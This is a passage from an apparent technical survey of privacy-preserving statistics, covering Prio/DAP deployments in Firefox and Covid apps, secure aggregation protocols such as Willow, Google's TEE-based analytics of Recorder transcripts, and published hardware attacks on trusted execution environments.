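The largest documented deployment started before DAP existed. During the pandemic, Apple and Google built a system into their phones that warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Public health authorities wanted to know how well the warnings worked, and ISRG started building a Prio service for this in the summer of 2020. The service was running by the end of the year, with ISRG operating one of the two servers and the US National Institutes of Health operating the other. By December 2021, ISRG had processed over 12 billion metrics, though one phone could send many. The service ended with the warning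 apps.

Firefox came next. Pitman (2023), in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, announced that ISRG would run one server and Mozilla would run the other and act as the collector, after pilots in a test environment. Pitman's example is how often people visit different web pages, which helps engineers decide which bugs to fix first but would be invasive if Mozilla collected it from each user.

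The code was still in Firefox in May 2026, including a component that counts visits and another that limits how many reports a browser sends. The code does not show how many reports Firefox sends, and most of the browser's telemetry is probably collected another way. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) describes network measurements from about 200 million monthly users, which Mozilla collects through Glean, a separate system.

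ISRG also offers Divvi Up to other organisations. Its first production user, in October 2023, was Horizontal, a nonprofit that makes apps for human rights defenders. A leaked record of who uses the app could alone endanger these users. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the service as in production but doesn't give the number of reports or customers. ISRG's engineers were still editing DAP in the summer of 2026.

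Apple's current use of DAP is harder to establish. Wang works at Apple, and ISRG names the company among its collaborators on the protocol. This shows that Apple has invested in DAP, but it doesn't show which Apple products send reports through it or who runs the second server.

### What keeps the operators apart

Users of ISRG's Prio service still have to trust that two organisations will not pool their shares, although ISRG argued when it launched the service in 2020 that users "won't have to just trust" that nobody would steal or sell their data. Educated Guesswork explains that the collector can safely run one of the servers if someone independent and trustworthy runs the other. Firefox uses this arrangement, and because Mozilla wants the totals and holds half of every report, a user who distrusts Mozilla depends entirely on ISRG not to share the other half.

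In the pandemic system, a government agency and the nonprofit ISRG ran the servers, and neither made the phones. Firefox has less separation, because Mozilla runs one of the servers and also writes the browser. In both systems the two operators were in the same jurisdiction, since all three organisations are American, and ISRG and Mozilla are both based in California.

ISRG and Mozilla also have close ties. A Mozilla employee sits on ISRG's board, alongside people from Cisco, Amazon and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and engineers from both organisations developed the protocol together. None of this suggests that they share data, but "non-colluding" here describes two organisations that work closely together and promise to keep their data separate.

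The main deterrent is probably reputation. ISRG runs Let's Encrypt, which serves more than 700 million websites, and a breach would put that service at risk for little more than browser statistics. In ISRG's annual report, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, praises ISRG's "unshakable integrity and reputation". A contract can add a penalty, but users are not party to it and would be unlikely to find out about a breach.

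Outsiders can't check whether the operators keep their promise not to collude, because collusion doesn't change the published total. Collusion also takes very little communication, because the leader already receives both shares of every report, one of them encrypted for the helper. If the leader keeps copies, the helper's operator only has to send it one short private key to let it read all the reports encrypted for that key. Publishing the server software doesn't solve this, since outsiders can't tell whether the operators run that software or what else they do with the data.

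Firefox takes the two public keys from its settings, which Mozilla controls. If Mozilla replaced ISRG's key with one of its own, it could read both shares. An outsider who inspected the browser could notice the change by comparing the key with the one ISRG publishes.

### Money, shutdowns and court orders

Divvi Up requires a second server, which the customer or another provider must run. The customer pays for that server and also pays ISRG, the organisation that is supposed to keep the customer from seeing the data. This creates the same conflict of interest that company auditors have, because an operator that refuses a customer's request to lower the minimum batch size may lose the customer.

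ISRG depends less on this income than a commercial operator would. In the first ten months of 2025, Divvi Up brought in 9% of ISRG's income and accounted for 19.2% of its spending, according to unaudited figures in the annual report. If ISRG's total income and spending were about equal, the service earned a little under half of what it cost. Grants and donations have helped pay for it. Divvi Up's listed funders include Google and Meta, two of the world's largest advertising companies, as well as the Ford Foundation and the Open Technology Fund. This support makes ISRG less dependent on any one customer but leaves the service dependent on donors.

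If ISRG closed the service, Mozilla could not compute any more totals from the reports, because its own sums are random numbers without ISRG's. DAP has no spare server to take over. Mozilla would have to find a new operator and give the browsers a new key, and it would lose any reports that the servers had not yet added up. The users' data would stay private if ISRG destroyed its shares and its private key. If a buyer acquired the key with the rest of the business, it could decrypt only ISRG's share of each report. Users would then depend on the buyer not to pool shares with Mozilla, because together they could read any old reports that the servers had kept.

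A court order has similar limits. An order against only one operator yields random-looking shares, plus encrypted ones if that operator is the leader. An order against both can expose every report they still hold, and a single American court might be able to issue one against Mozilla and ISRG. Using operators in different countries would make this harder. The surest protection is for both to delete the shares as soon as they add them up, but outsiders can't check that either.

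### The dispute over ad measurement in Firefox

In July 2024 Mozilla released Firefox 128 with an experimental feature called privacy-preserving attribution, an idea it had developed with Meta. Attribution is how advertisers find out whether an ad led to a sale. They usually do this by tracking people from one website to another, and Mozilla wanted to offer them an alternative.

Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* explains the design. Suppose a news site shows someone an ad for running shoes. The site can have Firefox record the ad on the user's computer. If the user later buys the shoes, the shop's website can request a report from Firefox on whether the user had seen one of its ads. Firefox encrypts the report and sends it through DAP to Mozilla's and ISRG's servers, and the shop receives only totals with added noise.

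Mozilla turned the setting on without asking users. They could turn it off in a menu, and it had no effect for people who had already disabled telemetry. After users complained, the Firefox chief technology officer defended the decision on Reddit, in *A Word About Private Attribution in Firefox*. The officer admitted that Mozilla should have communicated more, but rejected consent pop-ups as "a user-hostile distraction from better defaults". Using cookie banners as an example, the officer argued that most people accept whatever settings they are given, so asking for consent satisfies a few knowledgeable users and leaves everyone else exposed.

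The Austrian digital rights group noyb disagreed and complained to Austria's data protection authority on 25 September 2024. In *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024), noyb accepts that the method might be less invasive than tracking with cookies. It objects that Mozilla neither informed users nor asked for their consent, and that advertisers would probably use the feature in addition to cookies. It wanted Mozilla to make the feature opt-in and delete any data it had processed unlawfully.

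Mozilla replied that there was no such data. In TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature, but ready to "clear up" confusion* (2024), Mozilla spokesperson Christopher Hilton says that the company "should have done more to engage outside voices". According to Mozilla, Firefox 128 contained the code, but nobody had activated it and it had not recorded or sent any user data. An earlier version of Mozilla's help page had told users that the feature "is enabled in Firefox starting in version 128". Both statements could be true if the setting was on but the test had not begun, though users could hardly have known this.

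Mozilla later removed the feature. It says the test, planned for two of its own websites, was delayed so long that the results were no longer useful for the web standard they were meant to inform, and it does not mention the complaint as a reason. Work on the underlying idea continues. Mozilla and ISRG have designed a new type of contribution for DAP, suited to measuring ads across websites, and the IETF working group has adopted it. In his May 2026 update, Geoghegan also expected a new version of a separate draft on attribution.

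noyb's complaint concerns whether Mozilla may use people's browsers to measure ads without asking them. It does not claim that the cryptography was weak, and the objection would stand even if noyb accepted every proof in the Prio literature. DAP limits what the servers learn from a contribution, but someone who accepts that limit may still not want to contribute. An epilepsy patient, for example, might be sure that nobody will see their answer and still refuse to help a drug company estimate its market. Mozilla concedes in its post that some people object to advertising however private the measurement is, which is why it provided an off switch.

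Few people can judge a secret-sharing protocol from a pop-up, so Mozilla's argument about defaults has some merit. But people can decide whether to help advertisers without understanding the protocol, and that is the choice noyb wanted to offer. With an opt-in, the totals would describe only the people who agree, who may differ from those who don't. This is a weak reason not to ask people, though it is a reason to explain the purpose well.

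Firefox's 2026 code checks for the user's permission separately from the protocol. The basic component for sending DAP reports works whether or not the user has allowed telemetry, so that other features can use it. A second component checks the user's setting first, and according to a comment in the code, Mozilla's developers should always use that one for telemetry. The servers would accept a valid report from either component.

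## Adding up encrypted contributions with a single server

The two-server design needs a second organisation that users trust and that is willing to run a server. With secure aggregation, one company runs the only server, and users' devices keep that server from reading individual contributions.

The simplest version uses masks that cancel when the contributions are added. Suppose three users hold 1, 0 and 1, and each pair agrees on a secret random number as a mask: 5 for users 1 and 2, 7 for users 1 and 3, and 11 for users 2 and 3. In each pair, one user adds the mask to their value and the other subtracts it from theirs.

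| | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | + 5 + 7 | 13 |
| User 2 | 0 | − 5 + 11 | 6 |
| User 3 | 1 | − 7 − 11 | −17 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the users draw the masks from 0 to 100 and the arithmetic wraps round at 101, the three numbers look random except that they add up to 2. The server learns that two people asked about epilepsy but not which two.

### When a phone drops out

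Suppose user 3's phone runs out of battery after the users have agreed on the masks but before it sends −17. The server now gets 13 + 6 = 19 instead of 1, the true total for users 1 and 2, because nothing cancels the masks 7 and 11. It could ask users 1 and 2 for those masks, but either user might drop out before replying, which would leave more masks to recover.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) solves this with shared keys. Each phone has a private key and publishes a matching public key. Any two phones can compute the same secret number by each combining its own private key with the other's public key, and they generate their mask from that number. Each phone also splits its private key into shares and sends one to every other phone, encrypted, through the server. Unlike with Prio's shares, not all of these are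 needed to rebuild the key. With 500 phones, for example, any 251 shares are enough, while 250 reveal nothing about the key. When user 3 disappears, the server collects enough shares to rebuild that user's key, works out the 7 and the 11, and subtracts them from 19 to get 1.

Rebuilding the key creates a new leak. If user 3 was only slow, and the −17 arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can add 18 to it and read the user's 1. A dishonest server could also falsely declare user 3 missing. Each phone therefore adds a second mask of its own, say 40 for user 3, who then sends 23. The phone splits this mask into shares too. At the end, the other phones give the server shares of a user's key if that user is missing, or shares of the second mask if the user's number arrived, but never both. If the server falsely declares user 3 missing, it gets 23 + 18 = 41, and the 40 still hides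 the 1.

With a threshold of 251, the server would need 502 shares to get both secrets of one user, and 500 phones that give one share each cannot supply them. Phones that collude with the server can hand over both kinds of share, so the threshold has to be higher if some phones might collude. With a threshold of 334, the protocol can tolerate up to 166 colluding phones.

### Four rounds online

The protocol takes four rounds, in which the phones publish keys, exchange shares, send their masked numbers and help to remove the masks. If the server might actively cheat, the protocol adds a fifth round in which the phones sign the list of users who are still present. Without this round, the server could give different phones different lists and collect secrets it should not have.

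Bonawitz and colleagues tested the four-round version with clients in separate data centres, each contributing 100,000 numbers. A run took about 13 seconds and 0.95 MB of data per client with 500 clients, and 23 seconds and 1.15 MB with 1,000. Clients that drop out hardly affect the others but add a lot of work for the server, which has to recompute the masks between each missing client and every remaining one. In a separate simulation with 500 clients, the server needed 2 seconds of computing when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did.

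Those machines were all available at once, but phones rarely are. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that become available at a rate of 10 per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and by then the first ones may have gone offline.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system for training models on users' phones, reports that the server's computing load grew with the number of users and limited each run to hundreds of them. The system therefore ran the protocol separately for many groups. When a condition is rare, the group totals can reveal information about the groups' members. If 300 of a million users asked about epilepsy and each group has 500 users, about 86% of the groups will have a total of 0. Anyone who sees those totals learns that nobody in those groups asked.

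### One message per phone

In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a design in which a phone sends one message and can then go offline. Its first announced use is in SafetyCore, which powers the sensitive content warnings in Google's messaging app. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* describes it as a system service that helps apps protect users from unwanted content. Detection happens on the phone, so Google can't see how often it is right and wants totals that measure this.

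The announcement doesn't name the underlying protocol, but it is probably Willow or a close relative. Gascón and Raykova co-authored the Willow paper, and the two designs match.

Willow uses encryption in which adding ciphertexts adds both the underlying messages and the keys. In a toy version, the arithmetic again wraps at 101 and the number 37 is public. Each phone picks a small secret key k and a small random error e, and encrypts its value x as 37k + 10e + x.

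| | Value x | Key k | Error e | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 85 |
| User 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| User 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 58 |
| Sum, wrapped at 101 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 62 |

The server adds the encrypted values to get 62. To decrypt this sum, it needs only the sum of the keys, 6, and not anyone's individual key. It can then subtract 37 × 6 = 222, which wraps to 20, and get 42. The errors affect only the tens, so the last digit, 2, is the total.

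With numbers this small, an attacker could try every key. In Willow's experiments, each key is a list of 2,048 to 16,384 numbers, and finding it from the encrypted value means solving a lattice problem called ring learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible at this size. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the key. Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that the sum of the keys reveals only the sum of the values if the phones draw their keys and errors from a slightly wider range than usual.

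A committee of phones helps the server learn 6, the sum of the contributing phones' keys. Before the collection starts, the committee members create a joint public key, and no single member holds the matching private key. Each contributing phone encrypts its own key (2, 3 or 1) with the joint public key and sends it along with its encrypted value. The server can add up these encrypted keys too, so it computes an encrypted 6 and asks the committee to decrypt only that. In Google's version, the committee's help lets the server decrypt the total only with differential privacy noise already added.

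A dishonest phone that can see what the server receives could undermine this. It could add the encrypted keys of users 1 and 2, flip the sign, and submit the result as its own encrypted key. The keys would then add up to 1, which is user 3's key. The server could use it to open the 58, getting 58 − 37 = 21, which means user 3 holds a 1. To prevent this, every phone has to prove in zero knowledge that it knows the key it encrypted. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found and closed a gap in this part of Willow's security argument. The proofs need an extra property that stops an attacker from using other phones' proofs to help forge one.

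The committee still has to work in rounds, one before the collection and two after it, with at least one more if the server might cheat. But only this small group (100 phones in the experiments) has to do this work, and some members can drop out without stopping the count.

Neither Willow nor the 2017 protocol checks whether inputs are valid, so a modified phone can still send an invalid value such as 40. Bell-Clark and colleagues believe that an existing method for checking inputs would work with Willow. *OPA* (2024), a rival one-message protocol, includes such a check. Gascón and Raykova do not mention an input check.

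### What one message costs

Bell-Clark and colleagues measured the following costs per phone.

| Numbers in each contribution | Time to encrypt | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 ms | 53 KB |
| 100,000 | 8.5 ms | 494 KB |
| 10 million | 260 ms | 38 MB |

The phone also needs up to 1.8 seconds to produce its proof, but it can do this in advance, since the proof concerns only the random key. Most of the 53 KB is the encrypted key, which a phone has to send even for a single yes or no. Prio3 needs only 80 bytes for that, before encryption and message headers.

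Willow's server takes up to 407 milliseconds to check each phone's proof. Flamingo, an earlier protocol with a committee, needs only about 2.5 milliseconds of server time per client, but it requires a register of all the phones' keys and chooses in advance who takes part in each round. Willow's checks can run in parallel as the messages arrive. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that the computing for a million contributions would cost under 50 cents at Google's 2024 prices for spare capacity, even with 10 million numbers in each contribution. The estimate doesn't include data transfer, and a million uploads of that size would total 38 terabytes.

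### Announced and deployed

It is unclear how widely the new design is used. Gascón and Raykova write that they are already using it with the SafetyCore team, but also that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. They don't give the number of phones, the size of the committees or epsilon. The post is good evidence that a working system exists, but not that it already collects statistics from Android phones in general.

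According to Gascón and Raykova, Google earlier deployed two generations of multi-round secure aggregation at scale, though the need to keep phones online limited their use. It has also used TEEs, without this encryption layer, to compute statistics for its Recorder app.

### What a dishonest server can still try

The most direct attack on Willow is for the server to ask the committee to decrypt one person's encrypted key instead of the sum of the keys. The basic version assumes that the server won't do this. A stronger version adds verifiers, who may be another committee of phones. The server has to arrange commitments to all the encrypted keys in a tree, where each branch commits to the sum of the branches below it. The verifiers check that the tree adds up and that no contribution appears twice, and the committee decrypts only a sum that the verifiers have signed.

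This checking is a lot of work for phones. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest random spot checks as a less demanding option for companies that would suffer if anyone caught them cheating. With a million contributions and 100 verifiers, half of them honest, the paper's formula implies that each verifier would have to check about 46,000 entries, or up to 69 MB, for a 90% chance of catching one false entry. WillowFold replaces these checks with a single proof. For 8 million phones, the proof is under 60 KB, and a verifier can check it in less than a second.

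Gascón and Raykova do not mention verifiers. Google runs the server's part of the protocol inside a TEE, whose attestation is meant to prove that the server follows the published code, so the TEE may replace the verifiers, an option Bell-Clark and colleagues list. If so, the encryption would still protect users from someone who can read the TEE's memory. It would protect them less from someone who can change what the TEE does, because that person could ask the committee to open a single contribution.

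The server could also mount a Sybil attack, filling Anna's batch with its own fake phones. The verifiers can't prevent this because they check only that contributions are distinct, not whether they come from real people. The 2017 protocol relies on a register of phone identities to stop the server from inventing users. Willow has no such register for contributors, so the defence is to add noise to the total. If the committee does this before the server sees the total, the server can subtract its fake contributions but is left with Anna's answer plus the noise. How well this protects her depends on epsilon, which Google has not published for SafetyCore.

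It would be more damaging if the server chose the committee, since Willow protects nobody if the server controls half of the members. Random selection protects well against an attacker with a small share of the phones. If 10% of phones are dishonest, the chance that at least 50 of 100 randomly chosen members are dishonest is about 1 in 10²³. If 40% are dishonest, the chance is nearly 3%. But if the server can pick the members, it needs only 50 phones of its own. Flamingo chooses its committee with a public source of random numbers that the server does not control. Willow leaves the method open, and Gascón and Raykova write only that phones serve infrequently and according to their availability. Attestation could show that the selection code is fair, but not that the phones volunteering are real.

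Finally, the server could give Anna a different public key from everyone else's and hold the matching private key. It could then decrypt her key and read her contribution without the committee. Google has built the new protocol into an existing TEE system. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes that system, in which a phone accepts an encryption key only if it comes from attested software that appears in a public transparency log. The rules for processing the data must also be in the log. Google therefore can't secretly give one user different software or weaker rules, but somebody has to read the log to notice a bad entry that applies to everyone.

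None of these defences guarantees inclusion. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server can always ignore phones of its choice by claiming that their messages never arrived.

### What users and outsiders learn

A phone that contributes learns nothing about other people's answers and doesn't receive the total. In the 2017 protocol, it sees which other devices took part, at least by number. In Willow, an ordinary contributor sees only the committee's public key. With Google's TEE system, the phone can check which software will process its data before uploading it, but it gets no confirmation that the server counted its contribution. Willow's tree of commitments contains no private data, so the server could publish it, and a phone could then look for its own entry. If the entry were missing, Anna would know that the server had left her out, but she couldn't prove to anyone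 else that she had sent a contribution.

A reader of the published total learns roughly how many users reported a 1, but can't tell from the total alone whether users' contributions were included or whether the output is correct. In Willow, only the server receives the result, so a reader who doubts the company has to rely on the TEE's attestation.

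## Processing contributions inside attested hardware

Secret sharing and secure aggregation can add up numbers that phones have already computed, but they can't classify a voice memo as a reminder or a business meeting. A phone could label the memo itself with a small language model, but Cheu and colleagues point out in their October 2025 white paper that small models limit the quality of the labels and can slow the phone down.

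Google's alternative, confidential federated analytics, sends the encrypted memo to a TEE on Google's servers, where a program decrypts and processes it. Google's staff should see only differentially private totals. Google uses Provably Private Insights, a variant with a language model, in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech.

### From a transcript to a chart

Suppose Anna has dictated a reminder about her epilepsy medicine. She has turned on a Recorder setting called "Improve for everyone", which lets the app upload some of her transcripts for analysis.

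Her phone first fetches an encryption key from the key service, a program that itself runs in a TEE. The phone accepts the key only if a chain of signatures links it to the chip's attestation and to the key service's entry in Rekor, the transparency log. The phone then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which must also be in the log. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, in order, and fixes their privacy settings, including epsilon and delta. It can list several versions of the same analysis, so Google doesn't have to change the policy and the software at the same time.

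The phone can now go offline. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted transcript and later pass it to a worker, a program in another TEE. The worker sends its attestation to the key service, which releases the decryption key only if the worker's software and settings match Anna's policy. Her phone therefore only has to check the key service, and Google can start the workers long after she uploads.

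Inside the worker, a language model reads the transcript and gives it a label such as "reminder". The model reads each upload separately, and the software resets the model's internal state between uploads. The privacy guarantee depends on this separation. If the model read Anna's and Ben's transcripts together, Anna's words could change both labels, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change to one.

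The workers count the labels and send encrypted partial counts to a final program, which sums them, adds noise and drops every topic whose noisy count is below a threshold. The threshold is necessary because a rare topic can expose someone just by appearing in the results. Tandon's June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of a recording about an encounter with aliens. With Laplace noise of scale 1 and a threshold of 21, a topic with one recording has about a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, and a topic with 21 recordings has an even chance.

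The workers also limit how much one upload can add to the counts. If each transcript may count towards 50 topics, the noise has to hide a change in all 50, but a limit of one discards data from transcripts that cover several. The analyst can't look at the data to find a good limit, so the system sets aside a random sample of the uploads, estimates the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload, and uses that as the limit for the remaining uploads. No upload is in both groups, so the total epsilon doesn't increase. The percentile needs noise too, because an exact one could reveal Anna's answer to an operator who had filled the rest of the sample with fake uploads.

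### Recording that data have been used

The noise would not protect anyone if Google could repeat the analysis without limit. At ε = 1, averaging 100 runs with fresh noise would cut the typical error of a simple count from 1.4 to 0.14, and rounding the average would almost always give the exact count.

The key service therefore records which data an analysis has used. The record can be very short, such as a note that all data from before a certain date have no privacy budget left. The workers can run without changing the record because their results are encrypted, but Google must have the key service update it before decrypting a final result. If the policy allows one use and Google runs the analysis ten times, it gets ten encrypted results and can decrypt only one.

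Google controls the machines, so it could try to erase the record by restarting the key service. But the record and the decryption keys are in the same database, which exists only in the TEEs' memory. Several machines hold copies, so the database survives if one crashes. If Google restarts all the machines, it loses the keys along with the record and can't decrypt any of the stored transcripts.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an earlier version that used a program called a ledger to hold the keys and track the data. According to the project's documentation, *confidential federated compute*, the ledger's work and storage grew with the amount of uploaded data, which made it a bottleneck. The new key service is meant to handle billions of uploads a day.

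The key service also deletes data by erasing their keys when they expire. This requires the time, but the service has no trusted clock, so it uses the time that Google's machines report and never lets it run backwards. If Google set the clock far into the past, new keys would already have expired and phones would reject them. If Google set it far into the future, the service would erase the keys to data it already holds. Google therefore has a reason to keep the clock accurate while it is collecting data, but less reason once it has finished, when it could slow the clock to delay the expiry of old keys. Cheu and colleagues call the deletion time "best-effort" and acknowledge that outsiders can't verify it.

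### The system in use

Google first used confidential federated analytics in its phone keyboard, Gboard, to find common words missing from the dictionary. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the technique found 3,600 such words in Indonesian in two days. The previous method, in which each phone added its own noise, took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users.

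Epsilon also fell, from 10 per device per day to ln(3), or about 1.1, per device per week. Under the old limit, a device's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000 every day, compared with a factor of 3 every week under the new one. But the new guarantee depends on the TEE, while the old one held whatever Google's servers did with the reports.

Recorder followed in October 2025. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) includes a chart of transcript topics with ε = 1. Gemma 3 4B, an openly available Google model with about 4 billion parameters, labelled the transcripts on AMD processors. Google can also have a model judge how well Recorder summarises transcripts. In both cases, the noise protects users from disclosure but does not correct the model's mistakes.

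In June 2026, Tandon reported that all of Google's production workloads of this kind still ran on CPUs alone. Batches contained up to the order of 100,000 inputs. Limited speed and memory made it hard to handle larger workloads or models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google wants to add Nvidia's H100 graphics chips and its own TPU accelerators.

Google describes the privacy unit in two ways. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", as does Tandon, but according to Cheu and colleagues the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two are equivalent only if each user uploads once per published result. If Anna's phone made seven uploads in a week, the simplest accounting would protect them together only at ε = 7, which allows a factor of about 1,100 instead of 2.7.

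A Google team that wants to protect one user for one week therefore has to schedule uploads to match. The announcement does not include Recorder's schedule. Cheu and colleagues plan to put an encrypted ID in each upload so the TEE can group a user's uploads before adding noise.

### What an outsider can check

Google has published the source code, and its builds are reproducible, so anyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same program. An outsider can build the key service, compute its fingerprint and look for it in Rekor. They can do the same for the programs in an access policy. Phones also keep records of their attestation checks, and the project's documentation explains how to trace these records to the code.

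| What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|
| The log contains the software that the chip attests to | The chip's attestation is genuine, and its maker is not helping Google |
| The published code produces that software | Somebody has read the code and has not missed a flaw |
| The policy sets epsilon, delta and the number of uses | The privacy unit is what users think it is |
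| The keys have expiry dates | The key service's clock is right |

In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage published a guide to these checks and invited outside researchers to try them. Google's later announcements and Tandon's talk do not name anyone outside the company who has rebuilt the software and matched it to the log. Someone may have done so privately, but users have no published result to rely on.

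Even a perfect match would only establish which program is running, and someone still has to understand that program and the policy that governs it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), by Google researchers, warns that policies need to stay simple enough for people to interpret, which gets harder as the analyses get more complicated. For example, some methods of adding noise are safe only if the operator doesn't know which phones took part in a round, so the policy or the software also has to keep that information from the operator.

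Cheu and colleagues assume that the company that makes the TEE hardware is independent of the company that runs the service. This is reasonable for Google's servers with AMD processors, but it may become harder to defend if Google moves the language model to its own TPUs, because users would then have to trust Google for part of the hardware as well.

These checks are more about privacy than about whether the output is correct. The access policy deliberately omits the question the language model answers, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. Google can therefore change the question without changing the policy, but someone reading the chart can't learn from the policy which question the model answered. The policy also doesn't guarantee that every upload is counted, because Google could discard uploads before they reach a worker.

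### Six attacks on the hardware

The attacks below concern three kinds of TEE. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX (third-generation Xeon) and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
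| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX (third-generation Xeon) | Physical | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX (fifth-generation Xeon), AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
| SNPeek, 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | No special equipment | Information about individual users' inputs |
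| TDXRay, 2026 | Intel TDX (three recent generations of Xeon) | Control of the host's software | No special equipment | Most of the text of chatbot prompts |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software | No special equipment | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

### Reading encrypted memory

A TEE encrypts its data before they leave the processor for the memory modules. On current server chips, this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produce the same encrypted value under the same key. If a program stores one user's 0 in a memory slot and later stores Anna's 0 there, the two encrypted values are identical. An attacker who knows the first user's value therefore also learns Anna's.

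All three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its socket. In Battering RAM, the interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can bypass the TEE's access controls. Researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham built the device. KU Leuven says that those who could use it include data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes, and that the attack leaves no trace.

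WireTap's interposer reads data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built it from second-hand electronics and extracted the key that signs SGX attestations. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code outside SGX's protection. The attacker can therefore use a key stolen from one machine to sign false attestations for another that has no protection.

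Some of the same researchers then extended the method to DDR5, the newer type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took a key from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. When the chip signs an attestation, it processes a secret number in small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of every table entry, then watched which ones the chip fetched. This let them recover the secret number, and they needed only one signature to get the key.

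On AMD's Zen 5 chips, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Google's Recorder system uses AMD chips, and its key service also keeps secret keys in memory. The researchers did not attack that service, so it is unclear how hard its keys would be to extract.

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, and ran their graphics workload with no protection. Google would need to rule this out before its planned use of Nvidia chips could give users much assurance.

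### "Out of scope"

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also considers such attacks out of scope in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), and adds that the method applies to its fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors.

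This position makes sense if a bank rents servers from a cloud company and trusts the company's guards and technicians. It is much less reassuring for Anna, because the TEE is supposed to protect her data from Google, and Google controls the building. Chuang and colleagues also note that chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many services use TEEs so that users don't have to trust the operator.

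Some services now check that a chip is in a known data centre. This helps against a hobbyist who attaches an interposer to a server at home, but not against the owner of the data centre.

Better encryption would help, but it requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. Older Intel chips for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued that version of SGX partly because it was slow. Server chips also have to protect far more memory, up to a terabyte compared with 512 megabytes on the older chips. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

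In practice, a large company would have to open its own servers, connect the equipment and keep its staff quiet. The legal and reputational risk is much greater than the €50 cost of the parts. But the two-server design relies on the same kind of deterrent, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for it.

### Watching a TEE from outside

An attacker who controls the host, the ordinary software that runs the virtual machines, can't read the TEE's data directly but can observe which parts of memory the program uses and when. This doesn't require physical access to the hardware.

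Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Google, used this in *SNPeek* to test the code that Google had deployed in Gboard to find common words. They gave the program ten copies of the address "normal.com", and then nine copies followed by "embarrassing.com". For each new address, the program creates an entry and later takes one more step when it adds noise. The host could see the difference at both stages. The noise on the published counts doesn't hide the new entry from the attacker, who learns about it from the program's behaviour rather than its result.

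In a smaller example program, the attacker filled the rest of the target's batch with fake inputs, and a simple classifier could then always tell which of two addresses the target had sent. Another test used 1,000 popular websites, 301 of which had addresses that might reveal a user's language or country. The attack always detected whether the target had visited one of the 301, but it was less successful at identifying which one, scoring 0.44 out of a perfect 1.

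Zhang and colleagues tried to hide the number of entries by adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at the strictest setting they tested. This worked for the stage that adds noise, but the earlier counting stage still leaked through its pattern of memory use. The project that maintains Google's code acknowledged the problem and said it was working on stronger protection.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a host can recover the text that users send to a chatbot. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits it into words and parts of words and looks each one up in a table. The host blocks access to the table's memory, so the tokenizer stops each time it needs a blocked part. The host notes which part that was, unblocks it and uses the processor's cache to narrow the location down to 64 bytes. Because the table's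 layout is public, the host can work out the words from the sequence of locations.

From a single such recording, the researchers recovered text that was on average 91.5% similar to the real prompt with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar with Gemma 3. Running the model on a protected graphics chip wouldn't prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel and six companies that rely on such hardware to process AI prompts privately: Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

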